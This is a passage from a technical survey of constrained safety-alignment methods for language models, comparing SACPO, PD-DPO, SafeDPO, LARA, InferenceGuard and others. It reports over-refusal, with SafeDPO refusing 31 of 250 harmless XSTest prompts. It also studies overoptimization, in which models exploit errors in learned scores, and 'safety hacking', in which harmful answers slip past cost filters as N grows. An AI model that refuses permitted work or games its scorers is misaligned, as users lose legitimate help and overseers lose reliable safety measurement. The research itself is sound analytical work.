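π_ref · e^((r − λc)/β) = (π_ref · e^(r/β)) · e^(−λc/β).

The part in brackets is, up to a constant, the policy π_r that ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons would produce. The rest has the same form as a DPO problem in which π_r is the reference policy, safety is the reward and the KL coefficient is β/λ. SACPO therefore first runs DPO on the helpfulness data, with π_ref as the reference policy and coefficient β, and then trains on the safety data, with π_r as the reference policy and coefficient β/λ. The steps can be done in either order, and either can use KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled good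 or bad one at a time.

In the three-answer example, the helpfulness step gives 71% full compliance, 26% useful answers and 4% refusals. With λ = 0.36, the safety step multiplies these shares by 0.49, 1.43 and 2.94. Rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 42%, 45% and 13%, the same policy that training on r − λc in a single step would reach.

λ now appears only in the KL coefficient, so no label depends on it, but the developer still has to choose its value. The released SACPO model used β/λ = 0.025, which means λ = 4 if β was 0.1. *Stepwise Alignment* proves that its split is valid for the best λ. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, which presents a competing method, SACPO's performance guarantee includes the gap between the λ used and the best one. SACPO does not bound that gap.

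Errors can also carry over into the safety step, which in practice starts from an approximation of π_r. Comparisons of harm can't correct that model's mistakes about helpfulness.

### Finding λ before training

In *One-shot safety alignment for large language models via optimal dualization* (2024), Xinmeng Huang and others find λ first and then train the language model once with that value. Like LARA, their method finds λ by minimizing the dual function over scored answers from the reference policy. For the dangerous prompt with a limit of zero, the dual function equals 1.25 at λ = 0, 1.05 at λ = 0.36 and 1.66 at λ = 1, so the search stops near 0.36.

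The method comes in two versions. MoCAN takes its scores from a reward model and a cost model. PeCAN trains one language model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harm comparisons, and uses their log-probability ratios as scores. A ratio recovers a score only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, the β · log Z(x) term in the DPO formula. PeCAN can therefore measure only how much a policy's average cost has changed from the reference policy's, not whether an answer is safe.

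The main risk comes from sampling. The dual function averages e^((r − λc)/β), so with β = 0.1, an answer whose r − λc is one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the few best answers in the sample, and missing a rare, excellent answer can shift λ. According to Primal-Dual DPO, the guarantee requires Slater's condition, the Bradley–Terry model, and that the truly best policy also meets the limit under the learned cost model. Developers can't easily check this last assumption because they don't have the best policy to test.

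### Replacing the reward model with a trained policy

Yihan Du, Seo Taek Kong and R. Srikant, who wrote *Primal-Dual DPO*, also begin by training a model π_r with DPO on helpfulness data. Their method, PD-DPO, then fits a policy to the harm comparisons. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that cost is on one side:

c = (1/λ) · (r − β · log(π/π_ref) − β · log Z).

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model for harm leaves only r unknown, and β · log(π_r/π_ref) can stand in for it. The loss for a pair becomes

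−log σ((1/λ) · [β · log(π_r(y_h)/π_ref(y_h)) − β · log(π(y_h)/π_ref(y_h)) − β · log(π_r(y_s)/π_ref(y_s)) + β · log(π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s))]),

where y_h is the more harmful answer and y_s the safer one.

The reference policy cancels out of this expression, which simplifies to

−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_h)/π_r(y_h))]).

That is DPO on safety data, with π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the KL coefficient. SACPO's second step has the same loss when it uses DPO, so any difference in results between the two at a fixed λ must come from other choices, such as the learning rate or the starting model. PD-DPO adds a rule for updating λ.

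In the full algorithm, the current model answers a sample of prompts, and several people label each answer safe or unsafe. Applying the inverse of σ to the share of unsafe labels gives an estimate of the answer's cost. λ then rises or falls in proportion to the average estimated cost. The estimate is infinite when all the labels for an answer agree. If 95% of people would call an answer unsafe, ten annotators will all give it the same label about 60% of the time, so the algorithm needs many labels per answer.

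Du and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink as the number of λ updates, the number of labels and the coverage of the preference data grow. The proof assumes Slater's condition and the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, not to the final policy. Its error bound contains the square root of the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers. For text, that number is so large that the bound is not useful for a real model.

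The experiments used two simplified versions of the algorithm. One fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other continued from the λ = 2 model for 20 training steps and updated λ with the Peking University group's unified cost model, so it relied on the kind of cost model that the method was meant to avoid.

Both versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model built on Llama 2. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, scored with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models, the fixed-λ models did about as well as P-SACPO, a practical variant of SACPO with no guarantee, and worse than Beaver-v3. GPT-4 also rated Beaver-v3 higher. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, PD-DPO scored higher than every other method. PD-DPO was trained on one 96 GB processor, while the Beaver models needed eight 80 GB processors. Beaver-v3 also had three rounds of fresh data, so its lead on the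 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

The reward-aligned model, π_r, mattered less than expected. With 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, or about 270, average reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69 and the harmlessness score rose from 10.6 to 12.1. This may be because π_r can add little helpfulness on prompts that are mostly about safety.

When Du and colleagues loosened the adaptive version's limit from 1.4 to 1.6, its average cost rose from −2.5 to +5.6 and its average reward rose from −12.3 to 1.7. At their preferred limit of 1.495, the reward was −10.0 and the cost +3.0, both far worse than the fixed λ = 3 model's on the same test. Yet they report that updating λ improved the model substantially. That claim is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the adaptive version is hard to assess.

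### Folding safety labels into one DPO run

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires that no answer be unsafe, a rule that Dai and colleagues had considered too hard to train on. It gives every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The best policy then never gives an unsafe answer and chooses among the safe ones by helpfulness. In the three-answer example, it would give the useful answer 88% of the time and the refusal 12%.

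An unsafe answer always loses to a safe one under this reward, whatever the gap in helpfulness, so the labels need no λ. SafeDPO takes helpfulness comparisons with a safe-or-unsafe label on each answer and edits the pairs:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

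Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining data. An optional margin Δ, subtracted inside σ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, pushes the two answers further apart. The method needs no harm rankings, reward model or cost model.

Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy approaches the solution to the original rule as the penalty on unsafe answers grows. They also prove that the edited pairs give exactly the same loss as comparisons made under the infinite penalty, and that adding Δ leaves the best policy unchanged. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the reference policy gives a safe answer to every prompt with at least some minimum probability. The proofs describe the ideal optimum, which training for a few epochs doesn't reach. According to the unified cost model, the trained 7B model still gave unsafe answers 3% of the time.

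Swapping unsafe winners with safe losers improves safety more than filtering out the unsafe winners. DPO on the same data with the unsafe winners removed gave safe answers 50% of the time, against 97% for SafeDPO. Adding Δ = 10 to plain helpfulness DPO raised its share of safe answers from 39% to only 52%. With SafeDPO, values of Δ from 0 to 20 made little difference to safety, but Δ = 50 damaged helpfulness.

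SafeDPO loses information by dropping pairs in which both answers are unsafe, and how much it loses depends on the data. In the first round of Safe RLHF, 44% of pairs were of this kind. A prompt with only unsafe answers would drop out of SafeDPO's training altogether, and those are often the prompts on which the model most needs correcting. Safe RLHF's harm rankings can still show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

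### How the results compare with Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues compared most of these methods on 7-billion-parameter Alpaca models. They retrained Safe RLHF with a smaller batch to fit their hardware and used released models for SACPO and P-SACPO. The unified Beaver models scored answers to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with helpfulness scaled so that the starting model scored 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness alone scored 10. GPT-5.1 judged answers to the XSTest prompts.

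| Method | Safe, by cost model | Helpfulness | Safe, by GPT-4 | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Safe on harmful XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 0 | 53.0% | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 37.6% | 10 | 43.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 75.7% | 0.5 | 83.8% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 2.8 | 96.1% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
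| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 3.9 | 94.1% | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | 90.6% | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| MoCAN, λ = 2 | 49.8% | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

SACPO scores close to Safe RLHF on safety and somewhat lower on helpfulness. PeCAN reaches similar safety but loses nearly all the gain in helpfulness, and MoCAN hardly improves on the starting model's safety. A rival team produced the MoCAN and PeCAN figures by running the published code, and MoCAN might do better with a larger λ than the team tried.

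SafeDPO is the safest in every column. On XSTest, it gave no unsafe answers to the 200 harmful prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But it refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused only 8. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the requirement that the model never be unsafe, which makes it cautious about anything that looks unsafe. The training data may also contribute, since it consists largely of dangerous questions and has few harmless ones to show the model where to help.

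The size of SafeDPO's lead depends on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as judge, SafeDPO beat Safe RLHF by 58% to 36% on harmlessness and by 66% to 34% on helpfulness. Human annotators found almost no difference. Five annotators judged two answers from each model to 100 questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. GPT-4's helpfulness scores are also suspect, because it gave harmful answers lower scores even when they did exactly what the user had asked.

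When the first-round Beaver models are the judges, the helpfulness ranking reverses, with Safe RLHF scoring 10 and SafeDPO 1.3. Those judges closely resemble the models that Kim and colleagues used to train Safe RLHF, and its lead disappeared with every other judge they tried, so they attribute the lead to overoptimization. The C-DPO results and some of the PD-DPO results also come from these first-round judges.

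SafeDPO differs from Safe RLHF most clearly in training time. The SafeDPO policy trained in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including training its reward and cost models. With the same settings on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's answers were safe.

### What the direct methods give up

Most of the direct methods lack Safe RLHF's running measurement of average cost:

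| Method | Trained beforehand | How λ is set | Average cost measured during training | To change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models | Updated each round | Yes | Repeat the rounds |
| SACPO | Helpfulness-aligned model | By hand | No | Repeat the safety step |
| MoCAN | Reward and cost models | Computed from samples | Only predicted | Recompute λ and train once |
| PeCAN | Two aligned models | Computed from samples | Only predicted | Recompute λ and train once |
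| PD-DPO, fixed λ | Helpfulness-aligned model | By hand | No | Repeat the safety step |
| PD-DPO, adaptive | The same, plus a cost model | Updated during training | Yes | Continue for about an hour |
| SafeDPO | Nothing | No λ | No | Relabel the data |

When a developer sets λ by hand as a fixed weight on harm and nobody measures the cost, the limit has no effect on training, and the developer learns the average cost only afterwards. A check on held-out prompts, such as the one in HC-RLHF, would show whether the finished model meets a limit, but if it failed, the developer would have to choose another λ and train again. SafeDPO has no limit to adjust. Its Δ changes how hard training pushes against unsafe answers, so a developer who wants to allow slightly risky answers has to change which answers count as unsafe.

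DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers. If the safe answers in a dataset are mostly flat refusals, DPO has no better safe answer to reinforce, whereas PPO might sample one and learn from its score. Du and colleagues describe an online version of PD-DPO that gathers new comparisons and steers the model towards answers that the data cover poorly. They prove a guarantee for this version but test only the offline ones.

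With a fixed dataset, DPO can also favour answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. Annotators compare two of them twice and disagree, so the loss is lowest whenever the model gives those two the same probability. The loss is the same whether the model gives each of them 50%, or gives each 1% and the unjudged third answer 98%. If the third answer is harmful, no label in the dataset penalises it. Reinforcement learning would at least sample the answer and score it, although the score might be wrong.

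To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences, using DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss, respectively. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison and made both compared sequences less likely, including the preferred one.

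### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can still overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model. The log-probability ratio it trains is an implicit reward, fitted to the same limited comparisons that a reward model would be, and this ratio directly determines the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had found with a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost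 at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better, particularly with IPO, which kept it closer to the reference policy at the same β.

In the summarization experiments, models trained with a weak KL penalty often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The PD-DPO, SACPO, PeCAN and SafeDPO experiments all used three passes. Their data and learning rates were different, so their models may not have passed their peak, but none of the reported results includes a curve that would show whether they did.

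The safety steps of SACPO and PD-DPO may be more prone to drift than ordinary DPO. Their KL coefficient is β/λ, so a heavier weight on harm also weakens the penalty for moving away from the helpfulness-aligned model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 4, the coefficient is 0.025. In Safe RLHF as Dai and colleagues trained it, the effective KL coefficient instead grows with λ.

In the summarization experiments, the DPO loss and the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices were both poor indicators of summary quality. Correcting for answer length, a known shortcut, changed the quality curve but did not remove the decline. The developer therefore has to sample answers at intervals and have people or separate models score them. A model under a cost limit must be scored for harm as well as helpfulness, and a cost model is the cheapest way to score harm.

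## Applying the constraint while the model generates text

A developer who already has a reward model and a cost model can use their scores to choose which of the language model's possible answers a user receives, while keeping the language model's weights frozen. This removes the reinforcement learning or DPO stage but adds computation to every query.

### Choosing among whole answers

In Best-of-N sampling, the frozen model writes N complete answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model alone. To account for harm, the developer scores each answer with r − λc and must choose λ beforehand.

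Even a small N has a large effect. If no two answers tie in score, the returned answer beats a single ordinary sample N/(N+1) of the time, or 95% for N = 20. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives this figure and finds that no policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy could raise it by one percentage point. That divergence is usually given as ln N − (N−1)/N, or about 2.05 for N = 20. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when the model has few distinct answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for any N.

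Safe RLHF's theory leads to a different policy, known as the tilted policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^((r−λc)/β). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares it with best-of-N. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's reference probability by N · F^(N−1), where F is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. The tilted policy multiplies it by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Best-of-N therefore uses only the order of the scores, while the tilted policy also uses the gaps between them.

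In the dangerous-prompt example from earlier sections, β = 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to choose full compliance (reward 2, cost 2), a safe and useful answer (reward 1, cost −1) or a flat refusal (reward −1, cost −3).

| λ | Tilted policy: full compliance | Tilted policy: average cost | Best-of-20: full compliance | Best-of-20: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 47% | 0.2 | 99.97% | 2.0 |
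| 0.36 | 42% | 0.0 | 0.03% | −1.0 |

At λ = 0.30, full compliance scores 1.4 and the useful answer 1.3. The tilted policy weights them almost equally, but Best-of-20 nearly always returns full compliance. Setting λ = 0.30 to meet a cost limit of 0.2 would therefore give an average cost of 2 under Best-of-20. Over thousands of prompts, the switch from full compliance to the useful answer happens at many different values of λ, so the average cost falls more smoothly than in this example.

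*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) closes the gap by drawing N answers and choosing one with probability proportional to e^(score/β). The resulting policy's divergence from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Plain Best-of-N has no such guarantee for a fixed N. In an example with three answers of probability 75%, 20% and 5%, plain Best-of-N falls clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N reaches about 50. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates, and calculates that this method comes very close to the tilted policy with almost no extra computation.

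### Steering each token

Token-level guidance intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step it takes the likeliest next tokens, adds a weighted score to each one's log-probability, and samples from the result:

log π_ref(next token) + w · score(text so far, including that token).

With a harm penalty, the score is again r − λc. A model that is about to list instructions for a crime can then change direction before writing any of them.

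Unfinished answers are hard to score. To reproduce the tilted policy exactly, the guidance would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of e^((r−λc)/β) over everything the model might write afterwards, which is too much text to enumerate. Shortcuts can give different results. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and β = 1. After token A, every continuation has a score r−λc of 0. After token B, half the continuations score 3 and half score −3. The exact rule gives B a weight of about 10 and A a weight of 1, so the model picks B 91% of the time. With a rule based on the average score, the model would pick each token half the time.

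Chittepu and colleagues compare three such shortcuts. ARGS scores the unfinished text with a reward model trained only on complete answers. PARGS trains a model on partial answers but assumes that each one should have the same preference label as the complete answer, although a bad answer can open well. CD-Q trains a value function to predict the average score of the finished answer, which is a sounder target, though not the exact one.

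### LARA: setting λ from a sample of prompts

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) supplies the λ that these methods need. It does so by minimizing the dual function of Safe RLHF's constrained problem, in five steps:

1. Take 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data and sample 20 answers to each from the frozen model.
2. Score every answer with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Estimate the dual function from these scores, replacing its average over all possible answers with an average over the 20 sampled ones.
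4. Find the λ that minimizes this function by repeatedly halving a search interval. If the limit is slack, λ stays at zero.
5. Use r − λc as the score in Best-of-N or token-level guidance.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated λ is within a certain margin of the best λ. Part of the margin shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the rest shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per prompt. The margin is wider when answers to the same prompt have similar costs, because the dual function is then nearly flat and its minimum is hard to locate. The proof assumes that all scores are bounded, that the best λ lies inside the search interval, and that the dual function curves by at least some minimum amount throughout that interval.

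The theorem shows that more data helps, but it gives little information about how good 20 answers per prompt are. If reward, cost and λ are each bounded by 1 in absolute value and β = 1, reducing the part of the margin that depends on answers per prompt to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt. A smaller β would require far more. The theorem also concerns only λ, so it doesn't bound the cost of the answers a decoder returns.

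The meaning of λ depends on the decoder. At the minimum, the tilted policy's average cost equals the limit, so sampling whole answers from that policy would meet the limit on prompts like those used for calibration. Chittepu and colleagues treat this interpretation as exact for Best-of-N too, but the three-answer example shows that it is only approximate there.

The approximation worked well in their experiments. At every limit that was reachable and had an effect, the average cost of Best-of-20 was less than 0.15 below the limit. One likely reason is that calibration also used 20 answers per prompt. If β is small compared with the gaps between scores, nearly all the weight in the average falls on the best of the 20, so the search measures almost exactly what Best-of-20 will return. This would also explain their advice to use an N at least as large as the number of calibration answers.

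In token-level guidance, λ is a heuristic. The guidance doesn't sample from the tilted policy, so its average cost isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit.

### How LARA performed

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on Alpaca's instruction data and froze them. Calibration gave λ = 0.6 for Llama and λ = 2.0 for Qwen. With Best-of-20, smaller values exceeded the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness. A test on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

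They then compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, using the Peking University group's unified reward and cost models as judges. On Llama, Best-of-20 with λ = 0.6 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other decoding method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and improved safety only slightly. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q gave less harmful but also less helpful answers than the unsteered model. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall, including when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

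GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the Best-of-20 answers barely changed with λ, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. But GPT-4o-mini rated all three token-level methods as more harmless as λ rose, so its ratings can reflect the effect of λ when that effect is large. This supports the other explanation, that choosing among 20 answers from the same model makes less difference than the Beaver scores suggest.

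### Why a larger N can be less safe

A system can discard every candidate whose cost is over the limit and return the most helpful of the rest, instead of subtracting λc. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines what happens when the cost model wrongly passes a few harmful answers. It defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer whose predicted cost is within the limit.

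Suppose 1% of the answers that pass are harmful, and the reward model rates each of them above every safe one. This is plausible for a model trained to ignore harm. The system returns a harmful answer whenever at least one is among the candidates that passed:

| Candidates that pass | Chance of returning a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

*Safety Hacking* proves a general version of this. If harmful answers that pass the filter are more common than safe ones at the highest rewards, the probability of a harmful result approaches 1 as N grows, even if such answers are extremely rare and both models are accurate on average. Keeping the selection close to the distribution of passing answers bounds the risk at a level that doesn't rise with N, but it can't remove harmful answers that the filter let through. Scoring with r − λc has the same weakness.

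Pandit and colleagues score each candidate answer separately and penalize any cost above the limit, because a system answering one prompt can't estimate the policy's average cost. With only 10 candidates (N = 10), they got more than 90% safe answers, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Their candidates came from a model they had already trained for safety, so the figure reflects both training and selection. They also found that, with imperfect reward and cost models, increasing N indefinitely doesn't necessarily lead to the best answer.

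### InferenceGuard: a budget for each answer

LARA limits an average, so it still allows some harmful answers if others are safe enough. InferenceGuard, the method Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, gives each answer its own budget d and subtracts the cost of each new token. The remaining budget is part of the state that the next choice depends on. An answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty, or a very large one in practice.

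The safety theorem follows almost directly from the infinite penalty on answers that exceed the budget. A policy with a finite expected penalty must give such answers with probability zero. So if any such policy exists, the best policy keeps to the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The theorem needs no multiplier, and a low-cost answer can't offset one that exceeds the budget.

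The theorem describes an ideal policy, but InferenceGuard only searches for one. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to 128 tokens. If every continuation looks unsafe, it samples again and blocks the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions. If the last attempt also fails, it still returns its best candidate. Returning a standard refusal instead would enforce the learned budget far more reliably.

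A smaller network, called the critic, helps judge unfinished answers. It has 0.7 billion parameters and reads the language model's internal states, so it adds little delay. Its two outputs predict whether any budget will remain at the end and how helpful the finished answer will be.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a budget of 10. In the table, "fixed λ" means the system selected answers by a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost with λ = 5, and "budget rule" means it used the per-answer budget instead.

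| Language model | Method | Within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-500, fixed λ | 52.2% | 6.04 | −1.27 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-500, budget rule | 65.7% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | ARGS, fixed λ | 75.8% | 3.21 | −0.85 | 111 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
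| Beaver-v3 | None | 75.9% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Best-of-200, budget rule | 97.8% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 58 |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

On Alpaca-7B, about one answer in eleven still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's probability-one guarantee doesn't carry over to the working system. The two Best-of-500 rows again show the weakness of average cost, since the fixed λ gave the lower average but kept fewer answers within budget. Doubling λ to 10 raised the share within budget only to 54.0%. ARGS kept more answers within budget, mostly by cutting them short, and some were hardly coherent.

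The same learned scores guided the search and measured its results, so the table can't show whether the search exploited errors in those scores. Staying within budget is also not the same as being safe. A quarter of Beaver-v3's unsteered answers exceeded the budget here, while Dai and colleagues' annotators marked only 2.45% of its answers to other prompts as harmful.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but the average costs in the table are often below zero. With negative costs, harmless text early in an answer can add to the budget and allow harm later. Answers that stay within budget at every step still end within it, so the safety result holds, but the method may rule out a good answer that briefly goes over budget and then comes back under it.

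### Satisficing: a threshold at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds on economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough on most counts instead of the best on all of them. Its method, SITAlign, chooses each token to maximize helpfulness while keeping the expected harmlessness of the finished answer above a threshold. Because the threshold applies to each prompt separately, safe answers to one prompt can't offset harmful answers to another.

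The threshold of −12 is based on an experiment in which Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 20 answers to each test prompt and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens. For each candidate and each quality, it samples a possible continuation and scores it. It then calculates the multipliers with a formula, since a full search at every token would be too slow. The formula comes from a quadratic approximation around λ = 0, so it is probably least accurate when a prompt needs a strong penalty.

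The theorems bound how far SITAlign falls short of the best possible Lagrangian value, the sum of the reward and the weighted constraint scores. A policy can come close to the best total while missing the constraint threshold, because extra helpfulness can make up for a low constraint score. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that each answer is safe or that answers are safe on average.

On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4 compared SITAlign and an earlier method, which mixes several objectives at fixed weights, against the same baseline. It rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful as the baseline's more often than the earlier method's, by a margin of 22.3%. The safety requirement was mild, since SITAlign only had to match or beat the baseline on harmlessness half the time. The earlier method did better than SITAlign on harmlessness. Raising the required rate improved SITAlign's harmlessness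 up to a point but reduced its helpfulness.

SITAlign needs a great deal of computation. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and at each token the method considers 10 candidates and samples one continuation per candidate for each of two qualities. That makes 2,000 continuations averaging about 50 tokens, so the models generate roughly 100,000 tokens for a 100-token answer.

### Paying for safety on every query

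Timings from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues allow a rough comparison with training. Their Best-of-N runs took about 0.29 seconds per candidate, so Best-of-20 would take about 6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a single answer. A round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours of training, and the Beaver models needed eight processors. Ten hours on eight processors equals the extra processor time that Best-of-20 would use on about 60,000 queries, or InferenceGuard on about 4,000. The hardware differed, so these figures are only accurate to within an order of magnitude. A service with a million queries a day would reach 60,000 in about an hour and a half.

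Decoding methods also use more memory, because they need the reward and cost models during generation, while a trained policy needs them only during training. Best-of-N has to keep the language, reward and cost models loaded, which takes about 42 GB instead of 14 GB at 7 billion parameters each. The safeguard is also separate from the language model, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it.

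Decoding methods make it much easier to change the limit than PPO does, because a PPO-trained policy needs further training for each new limit. With LARA, the developer only has to repeat the search for λ. SITAlign recalculates its multipliers at each token, so each user could have a different threshold. InferenceGuard's critic was trained with a budget of 10 and might need retraining for a very different one, but a version without the critic can score unfinished answers directly. However, a decoder can only choose from what the frozen model generates.

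A λ that suits the calibration prompts may not suit real ones. If real prompts provoke more harmful answers, the average cost will exceed the limit. If they provoke fewer, λ will be higher than necessary and the answers will be less helpful. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues resample their 2,000 prompts many times and use the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. This accounts for random variation in which prompts they drew, but not for kinds of prompt missing from the set, because resampling only repeats the prompts they already have. Their calibration and test prompts both came from BeaverTails, so the experiments don't test a real mismatch between the two.

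An operator can watch for a shift in average cost more easily with a decoding method than with a trained policy, because the cost model scores every candidate before the user sees an answer. The operator can log the average cost of real traffic and recalculate λ from the logged scores. The log would still miss any harm the cost model fails to recognize.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Adding InferenceGuard to Beaver-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF, raised its share of answers within budget from 75.9% to 100%. Each query took 39 seconds, compared with 71 for Alpaca-7B.

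## Whether two models are harder to exploit than one blended preference model

The case for training two models combines three claims. People label helpfulness and harm more consistently when they judge them separately, models trained on those labels are more accurate, and a language model trained against them exploits fewer of their errors. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For example, a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that reinforcement learning finds.

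### Whether separate labels are cleaner

Dai and colleagues tested the first claim on the responses from their first round. Annotators gave one overall preference for each pair of responses, instead of ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained Alpaca-7B on those preferences with ordinary PPO. Annotators agreed on the overall preference 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness. By the rough formula used earlier for the accuracy ceiling, even a perfect model would match a single annotator's overall preference only about 74% of the time, compared with 81% for helpfulness and 79% for harmlessness.

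Annotators who agree on which response is more helpful and which is more harmful can still disagree about which quality matters more. Suppose the more helpful response is also the more harmful one in 30% of pairs, and annotators choose at random in those pairs. If they agree on two-thirds of the remaining pairs, their overall agreement is about 62%, close to the measured figure. The labels would then be noisiest where helpfulness and safety conflict, and a safety method most needs to learn from those pairs.

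The size of the advantage from separate rankings is uncertain. In the larger BeaverTails release, annotators who ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately agreed only about as often as annotators did on the overall preference in Safe RLHF. OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time on a single ranking, though they judged different prompts and answers. Instructions, training and the difficulty of the pairs may affect agreement as much as separating the rankings does.

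Dai and colleagues also report that researchers who checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall preference labels. However, the agreement with the labelling contractor let the researchers reject any batch with an approval rate below 90%, so the first figure partly reflects that threshold. If it excludes rejected batches, it overstates the difference between the two kinds of label.

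PPO on the overall preference made the model notably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Cleaner labels may explain the difference, but the single-preference run also lacked a cost model, safe-or-unsafe labels and a Lagrange multiplier. An overall preference also fixes a weight on harm that nobody chose deliberately. If annotators cared mostly about helpfulness, a helpful but less harmless model is what training on their labels should produce. The paper would have had to compare the two models at the same level of harm to isolate the effect of the labels.

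The ablation also provides little evidence about exploitation. GPT-4 compared each finished model with Alpaca-7B, once per run. Dai and colleagues didn't track scores from a stronger, independent evaluator as optimization increased, which is how Gao and colleagues had found the point where the learned score and real quality diverge.

### Whether separate models are more accurate

Dai and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the reward model they trained on overall preferences. The closest evidence on the second claim is the study of 54 small reward models by Tanwar and Atanasova, who used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their mixed models, as noted earlier, kept only about 60% of what the single-purpose models had got right between them. Ordinary accuracy, averaged here over the individual tests with equal weight, gives a milder impression:

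| Tests | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tests | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.3% |
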